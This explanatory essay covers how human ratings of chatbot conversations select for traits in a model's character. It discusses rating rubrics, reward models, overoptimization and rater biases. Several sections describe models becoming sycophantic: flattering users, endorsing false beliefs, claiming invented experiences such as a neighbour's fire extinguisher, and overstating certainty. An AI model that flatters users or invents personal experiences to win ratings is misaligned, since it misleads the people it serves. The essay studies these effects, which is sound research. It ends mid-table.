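# What crowd ratings of conversation quality select for in a chatbot's character

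## The questions raters are asked

Chatbot developers need to know whether one version of a system converses better than another. Casual conversation has no correct answers to check replies against, and automatic scores are easy to fool. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019) reported in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* that a program answering everything with "i am you to do and your is like" would have beaten every entrant in their chatbot contest on one word-overlap score. Developers therefore use raters, usually paid crowdworkers and sometimes ordinary users, who read a reply or a whole conversation and answer set questions about it. The questions, definitions and scales make up a rubric, and each quality it names, such as specificity, is a criterion.

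Developers use the answers to rank systems, and often also to choose between candidate replies or to train new models. The rubric then becomes a description of the character the chatbot should have, even if its writers only wanted a test. It implicitly specifies whatever behaviour would earn the highest scores from actual raters, which may be quite different from what the writers intended.

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) explains how raters should score Google's chatbot Meena by comparing two replies to "I love tennis": "That's nice" and "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" The score is called the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA). Two years later, Google added interestingness for its LaMDA chatbot, making the score SSI. The table applies both rubrics to these two replies and to two more invented here for illustration.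 Each percentage is the share of the rubric's criteria that the reply meets.

| Reply to "I love tennis" | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | SSA | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Purple rackets sing on Tuesdays." | no | no | no | 0% | 0% |
| "That's nice." | yes | no | no | 50% | 33% |
| "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" | yes | yes | up to the rater | 100% | 67% or 100% |
| "Nobody is quite sure why the score goes 15, 30, 40." | yes | yes | probably | 100% | 100% |

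Where raters score only whole conversations, none of the four replies gets its own score. On a voting site such as Chatbot Arena, the person who typed "I love tennis" would see two of the replies side by side and click on the better one. The Federer reply might win because it is friendlier, because it is longer, or because the voter likes Federer, and the vote would look the same in each case.

### Sensible and specific

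SSA consists of two questions in a fixed order. First the rater uses common sense to decide whether the reply is completely reasonable in context. Anything confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong means that it does not make sense. Only if the reply passes does the rater go on to decide whether it is specific to this conversation. "That's nice" fails here because it would do in dozens of other conversations. A reply that makes no sense automatically counts as not specific. The final score is a plain average:

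SSA = (% of replies marked sensible + % of replies marked specific) / 2

Raters are asked the second question because a chatbot can do well on the first with vague replies. "I don't know" makes sense after almost any question, so raters have to mark it sensible, though it is specific to none of them. To demonstrate this, Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot, a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters marked 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural dialogue model that the researchers considered clearly more human-like. On specificity, GenericBot scored 0% and DialoGPT 39%. The resulting SSA scores, 35% for GenericBot and 51% for DialoGPT, put the two in the right order.

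GenericBot still scores 35%, a fairly high baseline for a bot that contributes nothing. XiaoIce, a Mandarin-language social chatbot, scored only 31% in live conversation. The comparison is rough because GenericBot's score comes from fixed prompts and the researchers tested a reduced public version of XiaoIce. But volunteers who talked with XiaoIce reported that its replies showed empathy and personality, and SSA includes no question about either.

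Ease of rating strongly influenced which questions Google's researchers chose. In several rounds of pilot studies, they found that further questions added no information and that more subjective ones lowered agreement between raters. They offered the resulting score, SSA, as a proxy for human-likeness. But in conversations between two humans, raters marked 97% of statements sensible and 75% specific, for an SSA of 86%. A chatbot that scored 100% would therefore be specific more often than the people it was meant to resemble.

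### The third question

Google's *LaMDA* (2022) adds a third question, whether a reply is interesting, because a reply can satisfy the first two and still be unhelpful. The paper gives the example of someone asking how to throw a ball. "You can throw a ball by first picking it up and then throwing it" makes sense and fits the question, but a more satisfying answer would describe holding the ball firmly, swinging the arm and extending the elbow. Raters mark a reply interesting if it would probably catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it is unexpected, witty or insightful. SSI is the average of all three criteria.

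The definition does not match the example very well. The second answer is better because it would help someone throw a ball, but no part of the definition concerns usefulness, though "insightful" comes closest. The other terms describe a reply's effect on an audience, and a joke or a startling fact could earn the mark as easily as a good explanation.

Five raters label each reply, answering yes, no or maybe to each question. A reply counts as sensible, specific or interesting if at least three of the five say yes. If a rater answers no or maybe on sensibleness, that rater's other two labels count as no, and if the rater answers no or maybe on specificity, interestingness counts as no. Raters are instructed to choose the negative answer to any question when in doubt.

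It follows that the three percentages are nested. Anyone who calls a reply interesting has already called it specific and sensible, so across a set of replies interestingness can never exceed specificity, nor specificity sensibleness. GenericBot's interestingness would have to be zero, and on the same ratings its SSI would be about 23%. A funny line that would suit any conversation earns nothing for being funny. Once a reply is sensible and specific, though, the only points left to win are for catching attention. (The scores had consequences beyond evaluation, since the LaMDA team also used predicted ratings to choose which reply the user would see.)

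The instructions describe the conversations as hypothetical exchanges between "A" and "B" and don't mention that B is a chatbot. A rater who pictures two people talking has no reason to object when B claims to love Roger Federer. Meena's live raters, by contrast, knew they were talking to an experimental chatbot.

The word "specific" has at least two meanings in this literature. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) describes controlling a chatbot's specificity by making it prefer rarer words. In SSA and SSI, "specific" refers to how well a reply fits the conversation. *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues, 2024) adopts LaMDA's term and notes that it does not mean concrete language. The tennis example does not help raters distinguish these meanings, because the Federer reply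 both fits the conversation and names a concrete person. "Do you prefer clay or grass?" would fit just as well without any claim about the speaker's tastes.

### Enjoyment, return visits and votes

Many evaluations ask for an overall impression instead of ratings on separate criteria. In the 2018 ConvAI2 contest, paid workers chatted with a system for four to six turns, with both sides playing assigned characters, and then answered "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4. The winning system averaged 3.11, and humans in the same role averaged 3.48. The first edition of the contest, in 2017, used a more detailed form. According to *The RLLChatbot* (2018), human judges could vote individual replies up or down and then scored the conversation from 1 to 5 for quality, breadth and engagement.

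Answers to a general question of this kind also reflect traits that the form doesn't mention. Hugging Face's entry in ConvAI2 scored best on every automatic measure but came second with the raters, at 2.68. Dinan and colleagues looked for the reason and found that, over 100 conversations, the model began a reply with a question word 107 times, compared with 12 times for humans. They tentatively concluded that people disliked being asked so many questions. The organisers also invited unpaid volunteers to rate the systems. One chatbot received 5 out of 5 for a conversation in which the human mostly typed "Bye", and so many of the chats were senseless or offensive that the organisers discarded the volunteers' results.

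The Alexa Prize, a university competition that Amazon launched in 2016, relied on ratings from ordinary customers who talked to a voice assistant. According to *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), it asked them, "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?", and they answered with one to five stars. *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) describes the competition's target as a coherent and engaging 20-minute conversation with a rating of at least 4. Rating was optional, and only some customers did it. Wanting to talk to a socialbot again is also different from having had a good conversation with it. A user might well return because the socialbot flatters them, or might not return because it has already answered their only question.

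In *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019), Li, Weston and Roller objected to rating scales because raters use them differently and the first systems a person sees influence their later scores, which makes numbers from different papers hard to compare. Their raters instead read two complete conversations side by side, attend to one speaker in each, and pick a winner. The questions cover engagingness ("Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"), interestingness, humanness and knowledge. Facebook's researchers reused the wording in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020). For cheaper intermediate tests, they had raters compare conversations that each model had held with itself instead of with a person.

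Chatbot Arena goes further and drops the question. Visitors to the site type whatever they like, receive answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names afterwards. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that a consistent grading rubric is hard to set for so many different users, so they ask only which response is better. To turn votes into a ranking they use the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each chatbot *m* a strength ξₘ and puts the probability that *m* beats *n* at

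1 / (1 + e^(ξₙ − ξₘ))

Only the difference in strength enters the formula. It summarises how often a model wins and holds no information about why.

Arena's buttons combine two kinds of judgement. Choosing the left or right answer is relative, while "both are bad" is absolute, because the voter has to compare the answers with a private standard of what is acceptable. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Changes in prompts and in the site's interface did not account for the rise, and the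 same voters grew harsher over time. Star ratings and enjoyment scales rest on the same kind of private standard, so an average from 2018 probably cannot be compared with one from a later year.

### Fixed prompts, live chats and whole conversations

The same questions can yield different scores depending on what the rater sees. In static rating, every system replies to the same fixed openings. Google's set for Meena, later reused for LaMDA, has 1,477 openings of one to three turns each, and raters judge only the next reply. This makes systems easy to compare, but it also makes the scores depend on who picked the openings. Google's researchers drew partly on transcripts of the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test competition, and included personality questions such as "Do you like cats?" In one sample opening, the chatbot's side has already said that it mostly likes science fiction, and the other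 speaker asks for its favourite film. The reply "I love Back to the Future" counts as sensible, but saying it doesn't like films counts as a contradiction. A chatbot that admitted it had never watched a film would presumably fail too.

In interactive rating, a person chats freely with the system. For Meena, these conversations ran from 14 to 28 turns, with 100 conversations per model, and raters still labelled every reply. Cleverbot, an older chatbot, scored 44% SSA on the fixed prompts and 56% live. Adiwardana and colleagues suspected that it could steer a live conversation towards familiar topics, and that greetings and goodbyes, which it handled well, made up much of the total.

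Raters don't always take part in the conversations they rate. For LaMDA's quality data, one group of crowdworkers talked with the model and others scored the transcripts, whereas Alexa customers and Arena voters judge their own conversations. Someone reading a transcript can be more detached but has to guess what the user wanted.

Raters may be asked to score either single replies or whole conversations. A rater who sees one reply cannot notice that the chatbot made the same remark five turns earlier. Meena's basic version, for example, repeated itself towards the end of about a third of its live conversations. Even raters who see the whole conversation may miss repetition if it is short. Only 86% of the ConvAI2 winner's replies were unique, against 99% for humans, and Dinan and colleagues thought that this had probably not hurt its score because the chats were so short. Conversations on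 Arena averaged 1.3 turns in the January 2024 data, so habits that become tiresome over a week of use will hardly show up there.

A single score for a whole conversation does not show which replies earned it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, point out that the usual training methods need a score for each reply. They used recorded video conversations averaging 31 minutes, after which participants reported how positive they had felt. They then trained a model to divide that score among the individual utterances, so that the parts add up to roughly the whole, using the listener's facial expressions as a guide to which utterances deserved credit. Most developers instead collect ratings reply by reply, which is simpler but has blind spots.

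### Agreement and validity

In psychological testing, a construct is a quality that a tester wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or, in this case, conversational quality. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent ratings agree. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. A test can be reliable without having construct validity. For example, five raters might all agree that "ok" is a sensible response to "I love tennis", but their ratings would still be a poor measure of how well GenericBot converses.

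Li and colleagues tried thirteen wordings for their questions and kept those on which raters agreed most, so they selected for reliability. For interestingness, agreement ranged from about 70% to 87% depending on the wording. The trial was easy because raters compared a human with a weak, repetitive chatbot. It used one hand-picked pair of conversations for each of two tasks and about 20 answers per wording. A question that separates a human from a weak chatbot may not separate two good chatbots. Li and colleagues also warn that high agreement does not guarantee that raters read a question as intended.

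### What remains in use

SSA, SSI, the ConvAI2 enjoyment scale and the Alexa Prize question are now historical measures, tied to systems from roughly 2017 to 2022. Some of their terms lasted longer, and Chawla et al. and Lee et al. were both still assessing specificity in 2024.

In 2025 and 2026 the most visible form of human rating is the open comparison. Chatbot Arena, by then renamed LMArena, had collected over 3 million votes according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Other platforms use the format for specialist work. On Copilot Arena, programmers choose between code completions in their editors, and on SciArena, a community votes on long answers based on the scientific literature. According to Chen and colleagues, companies also monitor their users' ratings for signs that a new release has got worse, and developers train models on human judgements of which answers are acceptable.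 The training feedback includes both relative and absolute verdicts.

An open vote does not define quality, so researchers have to infer the voters' criteria from their choices. Some platforms have begun to collect evidence for this. *DSArena* (2026) describes a site where users compare complete data-science reports by two anonymous systems. The site records votes, the voters' reasons and measurable features of each report, so that researchers can check what the winning reports have in common.

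## How a rating becomes a trait of the model

Ratings affect a chatbot's character only when a developer uses them to train it or to choose between its candidate replies. Raters are too slow and expensive to score every reply, so both methods need a model that predicts their scores. Google used predicted ratings in both ways for LaMDA and described the process in detail.

### From 6,400 conversations to one reply

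The sensible, specific and interesting labels came from 6,400 conversations between crowdworkers and LaMDA. Each conversation was 14 to 30 turns long, and together they contained about 121,000 turns. *LaMDA* also reports 61,000 labelled turns, presumably because only half of the turns were the model's.

The team then trained LaMDA itself to predict the labels. Each training example consists of a conversation, a reply, the name of a criterion and the raters' label. For instance, the reply "not much" to "What's up?" gets a 1 for sensible in one example and a 0 for interesting in another. After this training, the network that writes a reply can also estimate how likely raters are to find it interesting. All the labelled data came to less than 0.001% of the pretraining data.

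When a user writes something, LaMDA generates several candidate replies. The system discards those whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, ranks the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and shows the user the top one. The team gave sensibleness three times the weight of the others because that worked well on all of their measures.

Suppose a user writes "I burnt my first loaf of bread today." The candidates and probabilities below are invented for illustration.

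| Candidate reply | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That happens to a lot of people at first." | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 3.55 |
| "Mine set off the smoke alarm, and a neighbour ran in with a fire extinguisher!" | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 4.11 |

The anecdote wins, even though raters are slightly less likely to find it sensible. It would still win if its predicted sensibleness fell to 0.74. LaMDA has never baked anything and has no neighbours, but the formula has no term for whether a reply is true of the model. The team had a separate measure, groundedness, for whether sources support a reply's factual claims. It would not count against the anecdote either, because raters skipped claims about people the public doesn't know, such as "I baked three cakes last week". The paper's reason for skipping them is that the model may be speaking for an "improvised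 persona".

The triple weight on sensibleness also matters less than it seems to. If almost all the candidates make sense, their sensibleness scores are about the same, and the choice depends on the other two scores. Raters found 92.3% of the finished system's replies sensible, so LaMDA probably chose among candidates mostly by how specific and interesting they were.

The team also used the predictors to choose training data. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, kept the 800,000 rated safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and trained LaMDA to write replies like those. This training changes what the model tends to say even when it generates only one candidate. If lively personal stories were more common in the 800,000 turns than in the 2.5 million, LaMDA learned to tell more of them.

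### The arithmetic of selection

The smoke alarm story is an example of a side trait, which is a trait that isn't among the rating criteria but becomes more common because it correlates with high scores.

Suppose that, among the replies a model might give to a prompt, flattery has a correlation of 0.3 with the predicted score, and that both are normally distributed. A reply that is one standard deviation above average in score is then, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average in flattery. The pretrained version of LaMDA drew 16 candidates for each reply. The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the top-scoring reply raises flattery by about

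0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 standard deviations.

A correlation of 0.3 is fairly weak, since the score accounts for only 9% of the variation in flattery, but the result is easy to notice. If a reply counts as flattering when it is more than one standard deviation above the original average, the share of flattering replies rises from 16% to about 31%. The share of the most blatant flattery, more than two standard deviations above that average, nearly triples from 2.3% to about 6.4%.

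Choosing from more candidate replies increases flattery, but each additional candidate adds less. The increase is 0.17 standard deviations for the better of two replies, 0.75 for the best of 100 and 0.97 for the best of 1,000.

Many traits are not normally distributed. A reply either contains an anecdote or it doesn't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of the rule that works for any distribution. Let *g* measure the trait, and let *U* be the share of the model's possible replies that score no higher than this one. Choosing the best of *N* replies then changes the average of the trait by

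N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. For example, suppose that a fifth of a model's replies contain an anecdote and that these are on average at the 65th percentile of scores. The covariance is 0.2 × (0.65 − 0.5) = 0.03, so choosing the better of two replies raises the share with an anecdote by 6 percentage points, from 20% to 26%.

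The covariance is computed across replies to the same prompt. If every candidate contains an anecdote, or none does, choosing between them cannot change how common anecdotes are. Ratings can therefore select for a trait only if the replies vary in it, and that variation has to come from the model's earlier training.

### Reward models

LaMDA's predictors estimate three named qualities. When raters only say which of two replies is better, developers usually train a reward model, which gives each reply a single number, and then use that number to train the chatbot. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena uses to rank chatbots. Here, each reply has a strength instead of each chatbot, and that strength is called the reward (*r*). If two replies have equal rewards, a rater is equally likely to choose either. If one reply's reward is higher by 1, the rater has a 73%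 chance of choosing it, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Training the reward model adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Everything that sways raters goes into this one number. Suppose two replies are equally good except that one opens with a compliment, and raters choose that one 55% of the time. To fit those choices, the reward model has to score the complimentary reply higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20, whether raters thought the compliment made the reply better or just felt a little friendlier towards it.

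The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira and colleagues describe the ideal result of this training: the new probability of each reply is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β is the strength of optimisation, and a larger β means a weaker penalty for change. In the compliment example, each unit of β multiplies the odds of a compliment by 55/45. If the original model opened 20% of its replies with one, the results are:

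| Strength of optimisation (β) | Replies that open with a compliment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

In every row, raters prefer the compliment only slightly, by 55 to 45. At high strengths, the model still offers one most of the time, because training pushes it toward the highest reward rather than toward matching that split.

The example assumes that compliments are unrelated to everything else the reward model scores highly. Shapira and colleagues warn that in practice the effect may not grow steadily, because strong optimisation gives more and more weight to the few replies with exceptionally high rewards, which may differ from the average high-scoring reply. They also tested the theory on sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. In their experiments, rewards were often higher for agreement than for correction, and the models' behaviour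 shifted in every configuration.

### When optimisation goes too far

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and check smaller reward models. They then optimised chatbots against the smaller models and checked the results against the gold model.

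The gold score at first rose and then fell, while the chatbots kept improving according to the smaller models. When they chose the best of *n* replies, the gold score followed

R = d(a − bd)

where *d* measures how far the chatbot's replies have moved from the original ones (the square root of a standard distance, the KL divergence), and *a* and *b* depend on the smaller reward model. The gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*. At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone.

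Random errors in the smaller model can't explain the fall if they are normally distributed, because the gold score would still rise, though by less. Gao and colleagues mostly blame replies unlike any in the smaller model's training data. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, so a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a chatbot trained on it will keep adding text after this has stopped helping. Length might also have been correlated with quality without causing it, since informative answers tend to be long but making an answer longer does not make it informative.

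Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) continued this line of research with larger models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and smaller ones with 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a new scaling law that fits the results closely (R² of 97% to 99%), and they too note that performance can level off or get worse beyond a certain amount of optimisation.

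These experiments are about reward models that predict the gold score badly. But if raters prefer compliments, even a perfect reward model will reward them, and collecting more ratings or training a bigger reward model will only reproduce the preference more accurately. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out this gap between the labels people give and what they actually want.

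### Changing the rubric and watching the model

The obvious way to test whether a rubric shapes a model's character is to change only the rubric. Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) did this for sycophancy in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They chose 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and courtesy, and gave a judge two rubrics for each, an "emphasised" one that rewarded the value and a "suppressed" one that rewarded its opposite. The judge was an AI model, so the experiment shows what a rubric does to a chatbot but not how human raters would apply it.

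The researchers asked another AI model, Claude Opus, to write a rubric for each value. They did not mention sycophancy, but many of the rubrics reward something very close to it. Under "supportiveness", the best responses "validate [the user's] views". The "courtesy" rubric describes a great response as one that "never contradicts or embarrasses the user". Under "social harmony", the best responses "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

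The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on each rubric. For every prompt, the model wrote eight replies, the judge scored each from 1 to 5, and training made the above-average replies more likely. After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested each copy on 3,328 messages designed to elicit agreement. They counted a reply as inappropriate agreement if it didn't challenge a claim that needed correcting.

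| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value suppressed | 36.93% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value emphasised | 39.88% |

For all 20 values, the rubric that emphasised the value produced more inappropriate agreement than the rubric that suppressed it. The average gap grew with training, from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, as would be expected if optimisation was amplifying a preference in the judge's scores. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points.

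The effect is consistent but small. The 2.95 points overstate the effect of emphasising a value, because the suppressed rubrics push the other way. Emphasis added about 2 points compared with the neutral rubric. On a finer scale of agreeableness, the uncertainty ranges of 38 of the 40 runs overlapped with that of the neutral run. The researchers had also selected the values by screening thousands for ones likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, the results went in both directions. Emphasising "self-expression" increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising "realistic expectations" or "clinical precision" reduced it. All of these results come from one small model and one training method.

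The experiment is also hard to use as evidence for side traits. The model's increased sycophancy might surprise someone who saw only the word "supportiveness", but not someone who read the whole rubric. The empathy rubric is a better test because it rewards validating the user's feelings and does not mention the user's claims. Emphasising empathy led to more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it, but even suppressing it led to more than in the neutral run. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models learn what a rubric's text rewards than that they learn things the text leaves out.

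Human raters may also reward agreement less than these rubrics do, since the same researchers found only a weak overall preference for validating replies in three sets of human comparisons.

### A rubric that forbids flattery

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the rubrics it used to train its Kimi K2 model for conversation. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model judged its own replies by comparing them in pairs against written criteria. It also trained on tasks with checkable answers, and the developers used the results to keep its judgement accurate.

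The first of three core criteria, "Clarity and relevance", favours short replies that fully answer the question, with one clear answer when the user wants a choice. The second, "Conversational fluency and engagement", covers natural dialogue, relevant observations, a fitting tone and few follow-up questions. The third, "Objective and grounded interaction", penalises unwarranted flattery and remarks about the user's question or the conversation itself. Two stricter rules forbid opening with a compliment such as "Good question!" and explaining why the reply is good. Moonshot added these rules to stop the model from winning comparisons with such tricks.

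Moonshot's developers had evidently noticed that charm can sway a judge, and they wrote the rubric to prevent this. But they acknowledge that the rubric may favour replies that "appear confident and assertive", even on ambiguous or subjective questions, because it rewards direct, decisive answers and the rules penalise disclaimers such as "I might be wrong". As a result, they write, the model may sometimes overstate its certainty.

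Neither of the two published rules mentions disclaimers. One bans praise for the user, and the other bans praise for the reply. The rules in use may have been stricter, or the judging model may have applied them more broadly than their wording required. In the second case, the trait came from the judge's interpretation of the rubric rather than its text. The report does not say how often K2 is overconfident, so its warning is a plausible judgment by people who know the system well, not a measured effect.

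### Selection or imitation?

A rival explanation for all of these traits is that chatbots pick them up from the enormous amounts of human writing they learn from. Humans flatter each other, tell stories about their neighbours and sound more certain than they should, and a model that imitates them will do the same, with or without raters. A small example comes from LaMDA, whose developers had it play Mount Everest for a geography lesson. It sometimes talked about the mountain in the third person. The team's explanation was that the training data mostly contain people acting as people.

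The best evidence for this view comes from models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three such models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, for three kinds of sycophancy. Each model first learns to predict text, then learns to imitate selected example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then goes through preference training. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 have a further stage that rewards answers a program can check. The table shows simple averages over the three models.

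| Kind of sycophancy | Text prediction only | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in sycophancy comes before preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, where siding with the user's opinion rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in the final stage, which followed preference training and used neither imitation nor preferences.

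These results are a serious problem for the idea that ratings are the main source of sycophancy, but less of one for the idea that ratings amplify it. In the formula that Shapira and colleagues derive for yes-or-no traits, the change is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the model already shows the trait. SmolLM3 sided with the user 91.8% of the time both before and after preference training. At that level, *p*(1 − *p*) is less than a third of what it would be at 50%, so even a strong preference for agreement would have had little visible effect.

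The stages in the table also overlap. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, but developers can use ratings to choose those examples. LaMDA's developers used predicted ratings to pick 800,000 turns for the model to imitate, so the examples reflected the raters' tastes. A comparison by stage would attribute any resulting trait to imitation.

Other studies of training stages suggest that the answer depends on the kind of sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models that had only learned to predict text rarely gave up a correct answer when a user simply challenged it, but did so after later training. The tendency to follow an answer the user suggests appeared very early in text-prediction training. The first result seems to conflict with the 68% in the table, but Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly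 forceful objections, some with arguments and citations, which a text predictor may simply continue. Findings about the earliest stage also conflict, since *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that a 2023 finding of sycophancy in models trained only to predict text did not hold up on OpenAI's models of that kind.

To test whether a trait comes from imitating people or from ratings acting as an implicit specification, researchers could start with a single model trained only on unfiltered text. They would train several copies on the same prompts at several strengths of optimisation, using a different rubric for each copy and random scores for one. They would also count how often people show the trait when answering the same prompts. If imitation is responsible, the trait should stay near the human rate whichever rubric they use. If the ratings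 act as an implicit specification, the trait should change with the rubric, grow with the strength of optimisation and, in some copies, become more common than it is in people.

Each of the two main studies did half of this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied the rubric, but they started with a model that had already been through instruction training, and even their neutral version agreed inappropriately in 38% of cases. Yang and colleagues covered every training stage but had only one training recipe per model.

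In 2022, LaMDA's developers compared a pretrained version of the model with a fine-tuned one. The pretrained version chose among its 16 candidate replies by their probability as text, adjusted for length, while the fine-tuned version chose by predicted ratings. The fine-tuned version scored higher on interestingness than the crowdworkers who wrote replies for comparison, though the team called this a weak baseline because the workers had little incentive to be interesting. The team reported quality, safety and groundedness for both versions, but not how often each claimed to have done things a chatbot can't do, such as baking a cake.

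## How raters arrive at a score

A reward model learns from the scores raters give, so any habit the raters have in common can end up in the chatbot. Before giving a score, a rater has to work out what the question means, form an impression of the reply, and turn that impression into a number or a choice. Factors unrelated to the reply's quality can affect every step. Psychologists described most of these factors decades before modern chatbots, while studying how people rated soldiers, employees and teachers.

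### Reading the question

Some questions leave more to the rater's judgment than others. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) asked 77 crowdworkers to score chatbot replies for readability and coherence. The instructions described a readable reply as easy to understand, fluent, grammatical and free of consecutive repeated words, but a coherent reply only had to be relevant to the topic and context. Workers who saw one question per screen, with no example to guide them, agreed closely about readability (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and hardly at all about coherence (0.15). When both questions appeared on the same screen, agreement was 0.74 for readability and 0.76 for coherence. Layout seems to have mattered as well as wording, although each of these groups had only 18 workers.

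Raters may also have no opinion until they are asked for one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, built a preference on the spot from surrounding cues, or understood the same question in different ways. Few crowdworkers had probably considered whether "ok" is specific before Google asked them. A rater with no settled view probably relies more on the layout, the examples and a general feeling about the reply.

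### The halo effect

The halo effect is the influence of a rater's general impression on their ratings of separate qualities. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, partly from ratings that army officers had given their men. The officers scored qualities such as intelligence, physique, leadership and character separately, but the scores correlated more strongly than Thorndike thought plausible. He attributed this to raters' tendency to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior, so that an officer who admired a soldier would mark him up on everything, including his physique. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) count Thorndike's work among the first landmarks of research on rater errors.

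Correlations alone can't prove this, because clever soldiers may really have been better leaders. A proper test has to change the general impression and keep the quality constant. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, did this by filming two interviews with the same lecturer, a Belgian with a pronounced accent. In one he was warm and said he enjoyed class discussion, and in the other he was cold and said he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 students watched one version, about seven minutes long, then rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

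On an eight-point scale, liking averaged 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found the same man's appearance irritating. His accent irritated about half of the first group and the great majority of the second. Nisbett and Wilson considered whether he had simply smiled more when playing the warm role, so they showed the films without sound to 34 other students. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in both versions. (A silent film could not, of course, check whether he had softened his accent.)

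The students were mostly unaware of the effect. When the researchers asked some of them whether liking the lecturer had influenced their other ratings, most said it hadn't. The researchers asked others whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had influenced how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said these traits had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had made them rate the traits lower. Sites such as DSArena, which ask voters for their reasons, may likewise collect sincere explanations that are wrong.

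Expectations can have a similar effect. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, an experiment from 1988, people who had been led to expect a warm lecturer judged him more humorous and a more effective teacher than people who expected a cold one. (In the better-known Doctor Fox lecture, an actor's lively delivery won good ratings for a talk with almost no content.)

A friendly tone could plausibly also make a chatbot seem more sensible or better informed. But Nisbett and Wilson's students were rating how appealing they found an accent, which is largely a matter of taste, so their task was more like judging whether a reply is interesting than whether it contradicts an earlier statement. High correlations between criteria in chatbot ratings would fit a halo effect, but they are no more conclusive than Thorndike's.

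### From impression to number

Two raters with the same impression of a reply may still give it different scores. The table lists the usual reasons, with invented examples on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Bias | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Scores are higher than the replies deserve | A rater gives nearly every reply a 4 or 5 |
| Severity | Scores are lower than the replies deserve | A rater never goes above 3 |
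| Central tendency | The rater avoids both ends of the scale | A brilliant reply gets a 4 and a senseless one a 2 |
| Anchoring | Scores move towards a number or example the rater has already seen | A sample reply marked 5 pulls other scores up |
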